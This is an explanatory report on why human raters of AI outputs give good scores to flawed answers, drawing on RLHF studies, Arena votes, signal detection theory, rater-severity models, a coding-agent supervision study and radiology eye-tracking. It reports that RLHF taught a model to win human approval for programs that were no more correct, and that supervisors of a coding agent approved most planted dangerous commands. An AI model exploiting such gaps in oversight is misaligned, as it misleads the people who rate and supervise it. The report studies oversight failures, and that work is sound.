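# Do human raters of AI outputs fail to notice flaws, or fail to penalise them?

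## How a flawed answer comes to get a good rating

People rate AI outputs to train AI systems, to compare them, and to decide whether an AI's work can go ahead. A rater here is anyone who judges an AI output, from a paid annotator to an expert reviewer or an ordinary user. Flawed outputs often get good ratings. The rater may have missed the flaw, or may have noticed it and given a good rating anyway. The score is high in both cases, so it takes some care to tell them apart.

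In *Plausibility as Failure*, a small University of Aveiro study by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), three academic researchers scored chatbot answers from 1 to 5 on a range of criteria. In a typical case, the chatbot LeChat was asked about bus passengers' refund rights after a delay. It answered fluently, but it brought in the rules for air travel, described refunds unrelated to delays, and gave a wrong phone number for the bus company. The researchers gave the answer top marks on at least some criteria, though their overall satisfaction dipped because the chatbot had not consulted the company's website. None of them reported the wrong phone number.

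A rater might read a fluent answer about bus refunds that contains a wrong phone number and give it 4 out of 5. In this report, a flaw is a defect in the output under some stated standard, and a wrong number is a flaw under any standard that requires accuracy. Several quite different things could have led the rater to give this answer a 4.

### Who rates, and what a rating records

Much rating is paid work that AI companies buy through contractors. Google may rely on as many as 12,000 such workers, by an organiser's estimate in The Nation (2025). Some ratings are used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score a model's outputs or choose the better of two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model so that its outputs earn high predicted scores. This training usually uses the raters' judgements but not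 their reasons. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which RLHF raised human approval of a model's programs by 14.3 percentage points but barely raised their correctness.

Other raters are volunteers. Arena, a public site, shows users two models' answers to the same question and ranks the models by the users' votes. Anyone who supervises an AI agent, a program that acts on the user's behalf, is also a rater in a minimal sense, because they approve or reject what it proposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of its plans.

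Most of these ratings are a single overall score for an output, or a choice between two outputs, with no separate list of errors. In one part of its experiment, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) asked annotators to score quality from 1 to 5 by "whatever criteria they feel are important". A score given this way combines the effects of what the annotator noticed, missed, liked and forgave.

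It is even harder to tell from a choice between two answers whether the rater noticed a flaw. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings and so has an interest in finding fault with free ones, describes an Arena vote about cake pans. One answer claimed that a 9-inch round pan is equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one (the areas are roughly 64 and 117 square inches). The other answer got the difference right but lost. Surge AI attributes this to the false answer looking more confident. That may be so, but the vote would be the same if the user had believed the claim, spotted the error and preferred the rest of the answer, or read neither answer closely.

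### Five steps from flaw to score

For the wrong phone number to cost the answer anything, the rater has to get through five steps:

1. Look in the right place. The rater has to treat the phone number as something that could be wrong.
2. Obtain evidence that would expose the flaw, for instance by opening the bus company's website.
3. Recognise what the evidence means: the two numbers differ, and the website has the right one.
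4. Judge how serious the flaw is.
5. Let that judgement change the score.

The first three steps follow *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervised a coding agent that sometimes handed over faulty code. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the fault. Testing a cancelled charge is sensible but also misses it. Testing one charge and an equal refund does expose it, because the balance should be zero and isn't. Even then, somebody has to realise that the balance is wrong, and some participants produced this kind of evidence without recognising what it meant. The sequence in the study ended with repairing the code, not rating it, so two further steps are needed to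 reach a rating.

Noticing, or detection, covers the first three steps. A rater has noticed a flaw once they believe it is there. Willingness to penalise is how far a rater who has noticed a flaw lowers the score, rejects the output or reports the problem. A rater who never opened the company's website did not notice the flaw, so their rating is not evidence of how willing they are to penalise.

Even experts can fail at the first step, noticing the flaw. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists to judge AI answers about papers the scientists had written themselves. Without prompting, only one caught fabricated citation details, and that was by luck, because the error was in the scientist's own name. With a checklist that named this kind of error, eight found it. The checklist always came second, so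 the extra look may account for part of the gain. Still, the scientists could recognise a false reference to their own paper on sight, so it seems that those who missed it at first had not thought to look.

Noticing a flaw is separate from judging how severe it is, and the judgement of severity can change with circumstances even when the flaw is the same. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people rated errors in image descriptions and took errors of colour and type more seriously when they had the visual context. Raters also disagree about how heavily to penalise the same flaw. In a study by Oliveira and colleagues, one evaluator complained that an answer about planning a train journey gave no actual train schedule, and gave it the minimum score for relevance. Another made the same complaint, added that travel costs were missing too, and gave an average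 score. The third gave the maximum score without comment. The first two noticed the same gap but penalised it differently, while the third may have overlooked it or may have thought it unimportant.

### Why "the rater did not care" settles little

The person who gave the 4 may not have cared, but a lack of care can affect a rating at two points. Willingness to check is how much effort a rater spends looking for flaws, and it affects only whether the rater notices them. Willingness to penalise affects the score only once the rater has noticed a flaw. One person can be high on one and low on the other. Some annotators surely look up every claim but hate giving low marks, and some harsh critics read only the first paragraph.

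The people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed talked mostly about checking. One participant in the coding study said the tasks "felt low stakes" and so did not seem worth more effort. An interviewee in an earlier round, on everyday use of AI, knew that their checking was poor and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Neither described finding a bug and letting it through. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human review of AI-written code decays into rubber-stamping because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. In this account too, reviewers approve flawed code because they have not looked closely enough to notice the flaws.

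Other evidence does not clearly show whether people missed a flaw or noticed it and let it pass. Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a test environment without knowing which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, the researchers swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic, which was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check, suspects that users approve requests by reflex, which would mean they fail to check them. The decline over a session fits that explanation. But the researchers recorded only whether testers approved the command. Some testers may have understood it and approved it anyway because they were not working on their own code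 and had nothing at risk.

### Reluctance, fair judgement and missing instructions

Suppose the rater did look up the phone number, saw that it was wrong, and still gave the answer 4 out of 5. The rater may think the error is serious and know that the instructions call for a lower mark, but be reluctant to give one, perhaps because every low mark needs a written justification. Another rater may reason that the user asked about refund rules, that anyone can look up a phone number, and that the error deserves a deduction of about one point. This is a judgement of severity, and if the standard leaves room for it, the rating is not a mistake.

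Both raters noticed the flaw and both gave a 4, so their scores can't be used to tell them apart. It would help to ask them how severe the flaw is, separately from the overall score. A rater who calls it serious but still gives a 4 is reluctant to penalise it, unless the answer has other merits that make up for it. If the rater calls it minor, the dispute is about severity and should be settled by the rating standard. If the standard counts wrong contact details as serious, the rater has misjudged the flaw, which is different from failing to notice it or being reluctant to penalise it. Oliveira and colleagues found evaluators who wrote negative comments next to positive scores. The comments show that these evaluators had noticed something, but not why they still scored the answers positively. They may have been reluctant to give a lower score, thought the problem small, or scored by general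 impression, which is what Oliveira and colleagues suspect.

An overall score also weighs a flaw against everything else in the output, as it should. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' standing in its votes and the accuracy of their claims. Part of that mismatch must come from errors that voters missed. Another part, as Arena points out, comes from answers that contain no false claims because they decline to say anything informative, and users are right to vote against those.

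Some raters follow instructions that don't ask about the flaw. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google told the contracting firm GlobalLogic in December 2024 that its raters should no longer skip questions outside their expertise. They were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the knowledge for the rest. A Google spokesperson said such raters could still give feedback on things like formatting. A rater with no medical training who gives a medically false answer a good mark for its layout has therefore followed instructions. Any fault lies with whoever later treats that mark as a judgment of the answer's medical accuracy.

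Answers that leave out something important can get good ratings in the same way. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes a hypothetical chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline. Neither reviewer can be called lenient or strict until somebody decides what the answer was for.

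### Three awkward cases

Noticing a flaw requires a belief about that particular flaw. A rater can believe that a number is wrong without knowing the correct one, but a vague sense that something is off is not enough. The difference matters because general unease can be mistaken for detection. Hosking and colleagues inserted answers that belonged to a different question, and annotators marked these as less factual, even though their instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. The annotators seem to have decided that the answers were bad and then marked them down for other faults as well. If such an answer happens to contain a false claim, the annotator will appear to have detected the claim without having noticed it.

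A rater may also suspect that the phone number is wrong but let it go because confirming this would mean calling it. The process then stops at the second step because the rater lacks evidence, and the failure is one of noticing and of willingness to check. The rater is not necessarily at fault. Checking facts by hand is slow, and Arena gives this as the reason its users' votes may not reflect factual accuracy. Some raters, however, would take a point off on suspicion alone. Researchers can estimate separately how much evidence a rater wants before objecting and how well the rater tells good outputs from bad.

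In the last case, the rater likes the flaw. The evaluators in the Aveiro study tended to treat additional or irrelevant detail as a bonus, and flattery may work in a similar way. A rater who mistakes three surplus paragraphs for useful context has not noticed the flaw. But if the rater knows that the paragraphs are irrelevant and that the standard counts this against the answer, and still adds a mark for the enjoyment of reading them, the rater has noticed it.

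### What a better error-finder would change

It matters in practice whether raters fail to notice flaws or fail to penalise them, because a remedy for one failure may do very little for the other. In an invented example, one group of raters notices 30% of flaws and marks the output down for 90% of those it notices, while a second group notices 90% and marks the output down for 30% of those. In both groups, 27% of flaws lower the rating, so nobody could use the scores to tell the groups apart. A perfect tool that pointed out every flaw and convinced raters that it was real would raise that share to 90% in the first group but only 30% in the second.

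Checklists and automated fact-checkers are imperfect versions of that tool, and they can only alert raters to flaws they missed. The second group had mostly noticed the flaws already and needs a reason to penalise them. Urging raters to be stricter can only supply that reason, and the first group already marks down nearly every flaw it finds. If raters in the first group respond by objecting more often without looking harder, many of their new objections will be to sound answers.

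## How noticing and willingness can be measured apart

Suppose that researchers show a sound chatbot answer to 100 raters, who give it 4.4 out of 5 on average. The researchers then replace one true statement with a false one, show the altered answer to 100 similar raters, and get an average of 4.0. An error that researchers put in on purpose is a planted flaw, and it is useful because somebody knows what there was to find. This one cost the answer 0.4 points, and two things went into that number:

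average penalty = share of raters who notice × average penalty from those who notice

If a flaw lowers the average rating by 0.4 points, that could mean that 40% of raters noticed it and took off 1 point each, or that everyone noticed it and took off 0.4 points on average. Adding more raters would make the estimate of the drop more precise, but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Individual scores don't help much either. If 40 raters take off a point and 60 take off nothing, the 60 may have missed the flaw, or they may have noticed it and thought it too trivial to take off a whole point, which is the smallest deduction a whole-number scale allows.

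The equation also assumes that raters who miss the flaw don't lower their scores. This is reasonable if the altered sentence reads as smoothly as the original, but not if the alteration makes the answer clumsier or causes the kind of general unease that led Hosking and colleagues' annotators to mark misplaced answers down for other faults as well.

One equation with two unknowns needs a second measurement. Psychologists have a well-worn way of getting one.

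### Evidence, and how much of it a rater wants

Signal detection theory took its modern form in the early 1950s, but Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces it to an explanation Gustav Fechner gave in 1860. Fechner was explaining why a person who repeatedly compares a 20-gram weight with an 18-gram weight sometimes feels that the lighter one is heavier. He proposed that the sensation of weight varies at random from one lift to the next, so a person who makes this mistake is reporting what they really felt.

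Rating can be described in the same way. Each output gives the rater some impression of wrongness. This impression is stronger on average for flawed outputs, but the ranges for flawed and sound outputs overlap, because a true claim can seem odd and a false one can seem familiar. The rater flags an output when the impression reaches a certain strength, called the rater's criterion. Flagging a flawed output is a hit, passing it is a miss, and flagging a sound output is a false alarm.

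The hit rate and the miss rate always add up to 100%, so knowing one tells you the other. Any further information has to come from how raters respond to sound outputs. Wixted illustrates this with a memory test in which people study 25 faces and then see the same 25 again. Someone who says they recognise every face gets a perfect score, but they could have an excellent memory or be an amnesiac who says yes to everything. Wixted calls this way of testing a surprisingly common mistake. A study that shows raters only flawed outputs makes the same mistake, because a rater who objects to everything would look like an excellent fact-checker.

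With both rates in hand, two formulas separate the rater's ability to tell outputs apart from the rater's readiness to object:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

To see why the formulas work, suppose a rater flags 40% of flawed outputs and 5% of sound ones. Only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.64 standard deviations above its middle, so the rater's criterion must be 1.64 standard deviations above the wrongness of the typical sound output. Similarly, 40% of a bell curve lies more than 0.25 standard deviations above its middle, so the criterion is 0.25 above the typical flawed output. The typical flawed output is therefore 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39 standard deviations above the typical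 sound one. This distance is the sensitivity, d′, which is 0 for a rater who can't tell flawed outputs from sound ones.

The neutral point is about 0.70, halfway between the two typical outputs. This rater's criterion is 0.95 above it, and that distance is c. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), a positive c means a bias towards "no", which here is a reluctance to object.

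### Two raters who miss the same flaws

Call that rater A, and compare A with a rater B who also flags 40% of flawed outputs but flags 25% of sound ones.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs flagged | 40% | 40% |
| Sound outputs flagged | 5% | 25% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.39 | 0.42 |
| Criterion, c | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Flawed outputs flagged with a neutral criterion | 76% | 58% |
| Sound outputs flagged with a neutral criterion | 24% | 42% |

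A and B both miss 60% of flaws, so they would look equally good to anyone who checked only the flawed outputs. But A can tell fairly well which outputs are bad and usually doesn't object to them, while B can barely tell. If A were persuaded to object more readily, until c reached zero, A would catch 76% of flaws instead of 40%, but would also object to more sound outputs. With the same change in c, B would catch 58% of flaws and object to 42% of sound outputs, which is only slightly better than chance. To improve, B needs better evidence, more time or more knowledge.

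The opposite mistake is to treat equally able raters as unequal. Wixted describes one person who correctly identifies 84% of old faces and 84% of new ones, and another who correctly identifies 98% of old faces but only 50% of new ones. Their overall accuracy is 84% and 74%, but both have a d′ of about 2, because the second person differs only in being more willing to say "old".

By the same arithmetic, a low rate of objection means little by itself. In the Anthropic experiment on permission requests, 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. If those testers also refused 13.6% of harmless commands, they could not tell the two apart. If they refused only 1% of harmless ones, their d′ was about 1.2, nearly as high as A's, and they approved dangerous commands mainly because their criterion for refusing was strict.

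These estimates are unreliable when each rater sees few outputs. If A rated 20 sound outputs, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. Two would have lowered A's d′ to 1.03. With none, d′ would be undefined, because z of 0% is minus infinity. The usual correction, which Wixted recommends, is to count half a false alarm instead of none, which gives 1.71. One false alarm more or less can therefore make the difference between A looking mediocre and looking quite good, so a study needs many sound outputs to classify individual raters. Pooling raters requires fewer outputs from each but gives only the group's average behaviour.

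### Why a high criterion is not the same as leniency

It would be convenient to read d′ as noticing and c as willingness to penalise. Unfortunately c covers more than that.

A rater rarely knows for certain that an output is flawed. Someone who wants to make as few wrong calls as possible should take into account how common flaws are, and should want stronger evidence when they are rare. The best criterion for such a rater is

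c = ln[(share sound ÷ share flawed) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With equal costs, A's criterion of 0.95 is exactly right for somebody who expects about 21% of outputs to be flawed. If A expects only 10%, the best criterion is 1.58, and A is objecting *too* readily. In a study where half the outputs contain planted flaws, A looks timid, but A may just have brought along sensible expectations from ordinary work, where flaws are less common.

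The consequences of errors have the same effect. A rater who expects half the outputs to be flawed would also end up at 0.95 if a false alarm were 3.7 times as bad for them as a miss, perhaps because the platform docks pay for mistaken rejections. Stanislaw and Todorov give examples from outside AI. People seem slower to recognise swear words than neutral words, possibly because they don't expect swear words in a psychology study and would be embarrassed to report one wrongly. Jurors want less evidence to convict when the sentence is light. Factory inspectors catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has moved rather than because their sensitivity has fallen.

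A rater with a high c may be unwilling to penalise a flaw or may doubt that the flaw is there, and a single yes-or-no answer does not separate the two. Researchers can separate them better by asking both "Does this contain an error?" and "Would you reject it?" about the same outputs. If a rater says yes to the first and no to the second, doubt about whether the error exists is no longer a good explanation. The remaining explanations are that the rater is reluctant to penalise the error or considers it minor, and a separate question about severity can help distinguish these.

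d′ also depends on which question raters are asked. A rater who spots every false claim but doesn't care about accuracy will have a high d′ when asked to find errors, but a d′ of zero when asked which outputs to reject, because they reject flawed and sound outputs at equal rates. Computing sensitivity from rejections or quality scores can therefore make a rater who doesn't care about errors look like one who doesn't notice them. Even when raters are asked to find errors, a low d′ doesn't prove a lack of ability, since a capable rater who never opens the source will also have one.

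Signal detection theory treats evidence as a matter of degree, which suits some flaws better than others. A weak argument can look more or less wrong, but a rater who looks up a phone number knows whether it is wrong, and one who doesn't has no evidence either way. Suppose A looks up 35% of the numbers, judges all of those correctly, and flags about 8% of the rest at random. A would then flag 40% of flawed outputs and 5% of sound ones, as in the table. If A became more willing to object and false alarms rose to 24%, hits would rise to only 59%, not 76%, because every extra objection would be a guess.

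Confidence ratings help researchers decide which account is right. They can plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each level of confidence. Signal detection theory predicts a curve, while some all-or-nothing theories predict a straight line. Researchers can also use the plot to test the assumption that impressions of flawed and sound outputs follow bell curves of equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ shifts with the criterion when this assumption fails, and that yes-or-no answers cannot test it. The assumption may not hold, since Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, puts the usual ratio of the two spreads in human recognition memory at about 0.8.

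### Models that estimate each rater's severity

Often there are no planted flaws, only a table of scores from many raters. Exam boards have long had this problem with essays, and a common tool for it is the many-facet Rasch model. Thomas Eckes sets it out in a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009):

ln(pₖ ÷ pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − τₖ

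The left side of the equation is the log-odds that a piece of work gets score k rather than the score just below it. On the right, θ is the quality of the work (for an exam, the candidate's proficiency), β is how hard it is to do well on the aspect being judged, α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step up to score k. Each extra unit of severity divides the odds of the higher score by about 2.7.

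Eckes fitted the model to scores that 18 raters gave in a German writing test. Despite extensive training, the harshest and most lenient raters were 4.64 units apart in severity. For the same essay, the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring grades were about 100 times greater with the most lenient rater than with the harshest. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) applied the same model to AI outputs, using eight people's ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Even after allowing for severity, the model's predictions were typically off by 0.89 points on a five-point scale.

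In this model, a rater who overlooks errors and a rater who forgives them both come out as lenient, because both give high scores, so severity can't be read as willingness to penalise. Severity is also relative. Eckes set the average rater's severity to zero, as users of the model commonly do, so a panel in which everyone is too lenient looks the same as one in which everyone is fair. And because the model estimates quality from the scores, a flaw that every rater misses makes the output look better than it is.

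The standard model's assumptions are a further obstacle. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that the model assumes all raters, severe or lenient, are more likely to pass better work. It can therefore hardly represent a rater who can't tell good work from bad. The model also assumes that raters are equally consistent and, usually, that a rater's severity is the same for every piece of work. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) drops these restrictions. Its version gives each rater a separate discrimination value and lets that value change over a session, which could detect fatigue.

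Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, instead recommend keeping the simple model and treating a bad fit as a warning about the raters or the scale. They also show why agreement between raters is weak evidence that the ratings are sound. Nine AI models rating social media comments agreed well on whether a comment called for violence, yet the steps of the answer scale were out of order.

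Lawrence DeCarlo's model comes closer to what is needed, because it brings signal detection theory to scores without requiring a known right answer. DeCarlo (2008), in *Studies of a Latent-Class Signal-Detection Model for Constructed-Response Scoring*, applied it to data from ETS, the American testing organisation. Each piece of work belongs to a true category η that nobody observes, such as 0 for poor, 1 for fair and 2 for good. In its basic form the model is

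P(score of k or lower) = F(cₖ − d × η)

where F is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Every rater has a discrimination d, which says how far apart the categories look to that rater, and a set of criteria cₖ, which say where the rater draws the lines between scores. A strict rater has high criteria and gives low scores to everything. A rater with a low d gives similar scores to good and bad work. With two categories and two possible scores, this is the situation of raters A and B again, except that the model has to work out which outputs are flawed.

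It does so from the pattern of agreement, so it needs several raters for each output. It assumes that, given an output's true category, raters make mistakes independently of one another. Fluent falsehoods break that assumption because they fool many people at once. Nearly all of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' scientists overlooked fabricated citation details, and such a model would classify work with that kind of flaw as good. The basic version also assumes that a rater separates every pair of neighbouring categories equally well. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) relaxes this assumption, which matters when raters easily tell terrible answers from passable ones but not passable ones from good ones.

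Even with a perfect fit, a low d estimated from overall scores may mean either that the rater can't see the flaws or that the rater doesn't mind them. Researchers have to collect data other than scores to find out which.

### Asking for a list of errors as well as a score

The most direct approach is to plant a flaw in an output and have each rater both list the output's errors and score it. The lists show which raters noticed the flaw, and those raters' scores show whether they penalised it.

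Researchers need each rater's scores for comparable sound outputs, because people who list errors may be harsher in general. In the opening example, suppose that 40% of raters list the flaw and give the answer 3.4 on average, while the other 60% give it 4.4. If the first group would have given the sound version 4.1 and the second group 4.6, the flaw lowered the first group's average by only 0.7 points, not the full point between the groups. It also lowered the second group's average by 0.2 points, so some of them may have noticed the flaw without listing it.

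The main weakness is that asking raters to list errors makes them look for errors. Raters who write the list first will notice more than they normally would. Raters who score first give a more natural score, but they may find a flaw only while writing the list, which makes it look as though they had known about it and let it pass. Some may also hunt for errors to justify a low score they already gave. Assigning the order at random shows how large these effects are but doesn't remove them.

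### Showing the flaw and asking again

Researchers can also point out the flaw and ask the rater for a new score. A rater who had missed the flaw now has a reason to lower the score, while one who had already taken it into account does not.

This gives an estimate of how many raters noticed the flaw. The sound answer scored 4.4 and the flawed one 4.0, an unaided penalty of 0.4 points. If raters who have the flaw pointed out to them give the flawed answer 3.4, their penalty is 1 point, which implies that 40% of the unaided raters had noticed the flaw. If they still give it 4.0, all the unaided raters had noticed the flaw and thought it worth 0.4 points.

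The estimate is accurate only if pointing out the flaw changes nothing except what raters know. Pointing it out probably also implies that the flaw matters. If this pushes the average down to 3.1, the penalty becomes 1.3 points and the estimate of noticing falls to 31%, when the truth is still 40%. Raters who have already given a score may also stick to it to avoid looking careless, which would push the estimate up. Researchers can avoid this second problem by using a new group that sees the flaw marked from the start. Marking a harmless detail for another group gives some idea of how much raters respond to the marking itself. Researchers should also ask whether raters accept that the flaw is real, because someone who disputes the correction still has not noticed the flaw.

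### Forcing a choice between a flawed and a sound version

If raters see the sound and flawed versions side by side and have to say which contains the error, their general reluctance to object no longer matters. Wixted explains that they pick whichever version gives the stronger signal. On the assumptions behind the table, rater A would choose correctly about 84% of the time and rater B about 62%.

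The two versions must differ only in the flaw. Ordinary preference votes don't meet this condition. For example, the Arena answers about cake pans differed in much more than the false claim about pan size. The question also matters, because a rater who is asked which version is *better* may see the error, not care, and choose at random. Asking separately which version has the error and which one the rater prefers would reveal this indifference.

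Comparing two answers side by side makes a flaw easier to notice. If the answers are nearly identical but give different phone numbers, the rater can see where to look, which people reading a single answer often can't. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit on noticing than to a measure of it in normal use. The rater's choice also doesn't show how heavily they would penalise the flaw, because someone who thinks it trivial and someone who thinks it disgraceful will both prefer the correct version.

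### Keeping the flaw and changing the reasons to object

The remaining approach keeps the output the same and changes the conditions, such as the pay for catching errors, the effort of rejecting an output, or a label saying who wrote it. If people object more often to the same flaw when they are paid more for objecting, the flaw itself can't explain the increase. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this design with d′ and c to study AI models acting as overseers.

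However, a bonus for each error found may also make raters object more by giving them a reason to open the sources, which improves noticing, as well as a reason to speak up. Including sound outputs makes it possible to separate these effects. If hits and false alarms rise together while d′ stays the same, the criterion has moved, but if only hits rise, raters have become better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones.

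A change intended to affect only the criterion may also affect sensitivity. Cacioli expected temperature, a setting that controls how random an AI model's answers are, to affect only the criterion, and tested this on three models. Raising the temperature moved the criterion but also changed measured sensitivity, partly because it altered the answers. Similarly, a bonus or a warning can change how human raters read.

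One way around this is to announce the bonus only after raters have finished reading and can no longer open the output or its sources. They can still search their memories, but they can't check anything further. Another way is to point out the flaw to every rater and vary the reward for objecting. When all the raters know about the flaw and accept that it is real, differences between the reward groups must come from how seriously they take it or how willing they are to mark it down.

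## Studies that follow reviewers step by step

A finished rating doesn't show how the rater reached it, so some researchers record the steps as people take them. Dissanayake and colleagues followed the process furthest. Each of their 36 participants had a coding agent write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and two had a silent defect, meaning a fault those tests did not expose. Participants had to get the tests to pass before handing the code over, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could also read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and rewrite any of the code. The researchers logged all of this and worked out how far each participant got in 71 tasks with a silent defect.

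| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Participant checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Participant tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect and missed its meaning | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect, but the repair failed | 4 |
| Participant repaired the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required tests, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 40 tasks they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. For example, one participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capital letters, tested this, and found that the code failed. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of these 35 tasks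 and repaired it in 26. They repaired two more defects without a targeted test, for a total of 28.

That leaves 43 failures. Participants recognised the defect in only four of these, and then failed to repair it. In about four-fifths of the failures, the participant never produced any evidence of the defect.

### Could some of them have seen the bug and let it through?

A few participants could have noticed a fault and ignored it. The researchers inferred recognition from what people did, so someone who saw that a total was wrong and did nothing would look the same in the logs as someone who didn't realise it was wrong. The five tasks in the fourth row of the table might include some faults that participants noticed and ignored. So might the rows above it, if a participant spotted the fault by reading the code and did nothing.

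After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 failures, they answered 4 or 5. If those answers were honest, participants knowingly submitted faulty code in at most nine failures. Even in those nine, a middling rating could just as well reflect ordinary doubt.

The study was a weak test of whether people are willing to penalise flaws they notice, though. Reporting a bug to a coding agent offends nobody, and the agent will attempt the repair on request. A paid annotator who has to justify every low mark has more reason to keep quiet. The study does show that people can pass a lot of faulty work even when they have almost no reason to be lenient.

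### Careless or out of their depth?

It is less clear why so many participants tested the wrong things. The researchers had interviewed 12 people before the coding study. The interviewee with the "discipline problem" was unwilling to check, while another said that when they were really busy they might not even realise they had stopped paying attention.

Some of the programmers' results also look like lapses of attention. Participants repaired a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Programmers don't lose their skill over one task, so the visible failure probably made them more careful for a short while. But the group with the intervening task had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

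Other results suggest that skill played a part. Participants who called themselves beginners repaired 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Repair rates varied even more by defect. Nine of 12 participants repaired the billing code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 repaired a timetable function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Participants spent longer on the timetable task than on the billing task, 8.7 minutes against 6.1 on average, so haste can't be the whole explanation.

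After seeing the results for their first three pieces of code halfway through the session, participants repaired 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first half. They were no more likely to check beyond the required tests (92% before, 91% after), but recognition rose from 31% to 54%. One participant said the results suggested that there "might be a trap in the questions". Suspicion seems to have made people choose better tests and read the output more carefully, though practice may have contributed. Readiness to complain can't by itself explain the gain, because participants succeeded only if the repaired code worked.

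### Looking straight at a flaw

Logs of test runs can't show whether somebody's eyes ever rested on the faulty line. Radiologists have had a method for this kind of question since 1978, when Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians who were searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe how the three sorted the nodules that clinicians missed:

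- In a search error, the clinician never looked at the nodule.
- In a recognition error, the clinician's eyes landed on it briefly and moved on.
- In a decision error, the clinician looked at it for a long time, or repeatedly, and still did not report it.

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 30% of the missed nodules were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. The threshold between recognition and decision errors was a gaze of 600 milliseconds within 2.8 degrees of the nodule.

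Clinicians probably misinterpreted the nodules in the 45% labelled "decision errors", rather than recognising them and letting them pass. For *Detection or decision errors?* (2004), Manning, Ethell and Donovan tracked the eyes of four experienced radiologists and found that they had looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average. In 65% of the misses, the gaze lasted more than a second. The researchers concluded that the radiologists had seen the shape and misinterpreted it, because a nodule can look very much like normal anatomy. A radiologist who mistakes a tumour for a blood vessel has failed to notice the tumour, just as the programmers who misread their own test results failed to notice the bug.

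Some decision errors may still involve reluctance to report. Brunyé and colleagues describe an experiment by Berbaum's group in which finding one nodule changed radiologists' willingness to report others but did not make the radiologists worse at detecting them. In signal detection terms, the first find seems to have shifted their criterion.

The boundary between recognition and decision errors is also rather arbitrary. The review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* objects that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single cut-off time may put misses in the wrong category. Measuring whether the eyes reached the nodule at all is more reliable, although the result still depends on how close a gaze must come to count.

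The shares of 30%, 25% and 45% also would not necessarily apply to other kinds of reviewing. Jeremy Wolfe's *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the traditional view that the three errors are about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. The proportions can be very different in three-dimensional scans. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* cites a study in which readers of virtual colonoscopies made almost no search errors and mostly made recognition errors, while readers of lung CT scans made relatively few decision errors.

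A lung CT scan is a stack of many images, so a reader can easily fail to look at parts of it. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade outlet, reported an experiment in which radiologists searched only 27% of the lung tissue on average. The scans contained 157 nodules. Depending on the radiologist, between 86 and 143 of these came close enough to the centre of gaze to count as covered. The least successful reader covered 100 nodules and reported 47, missing 57 without looking at them and another 53 after looking. Telling this reader to look everywhere would therefore address only about half of the misses.

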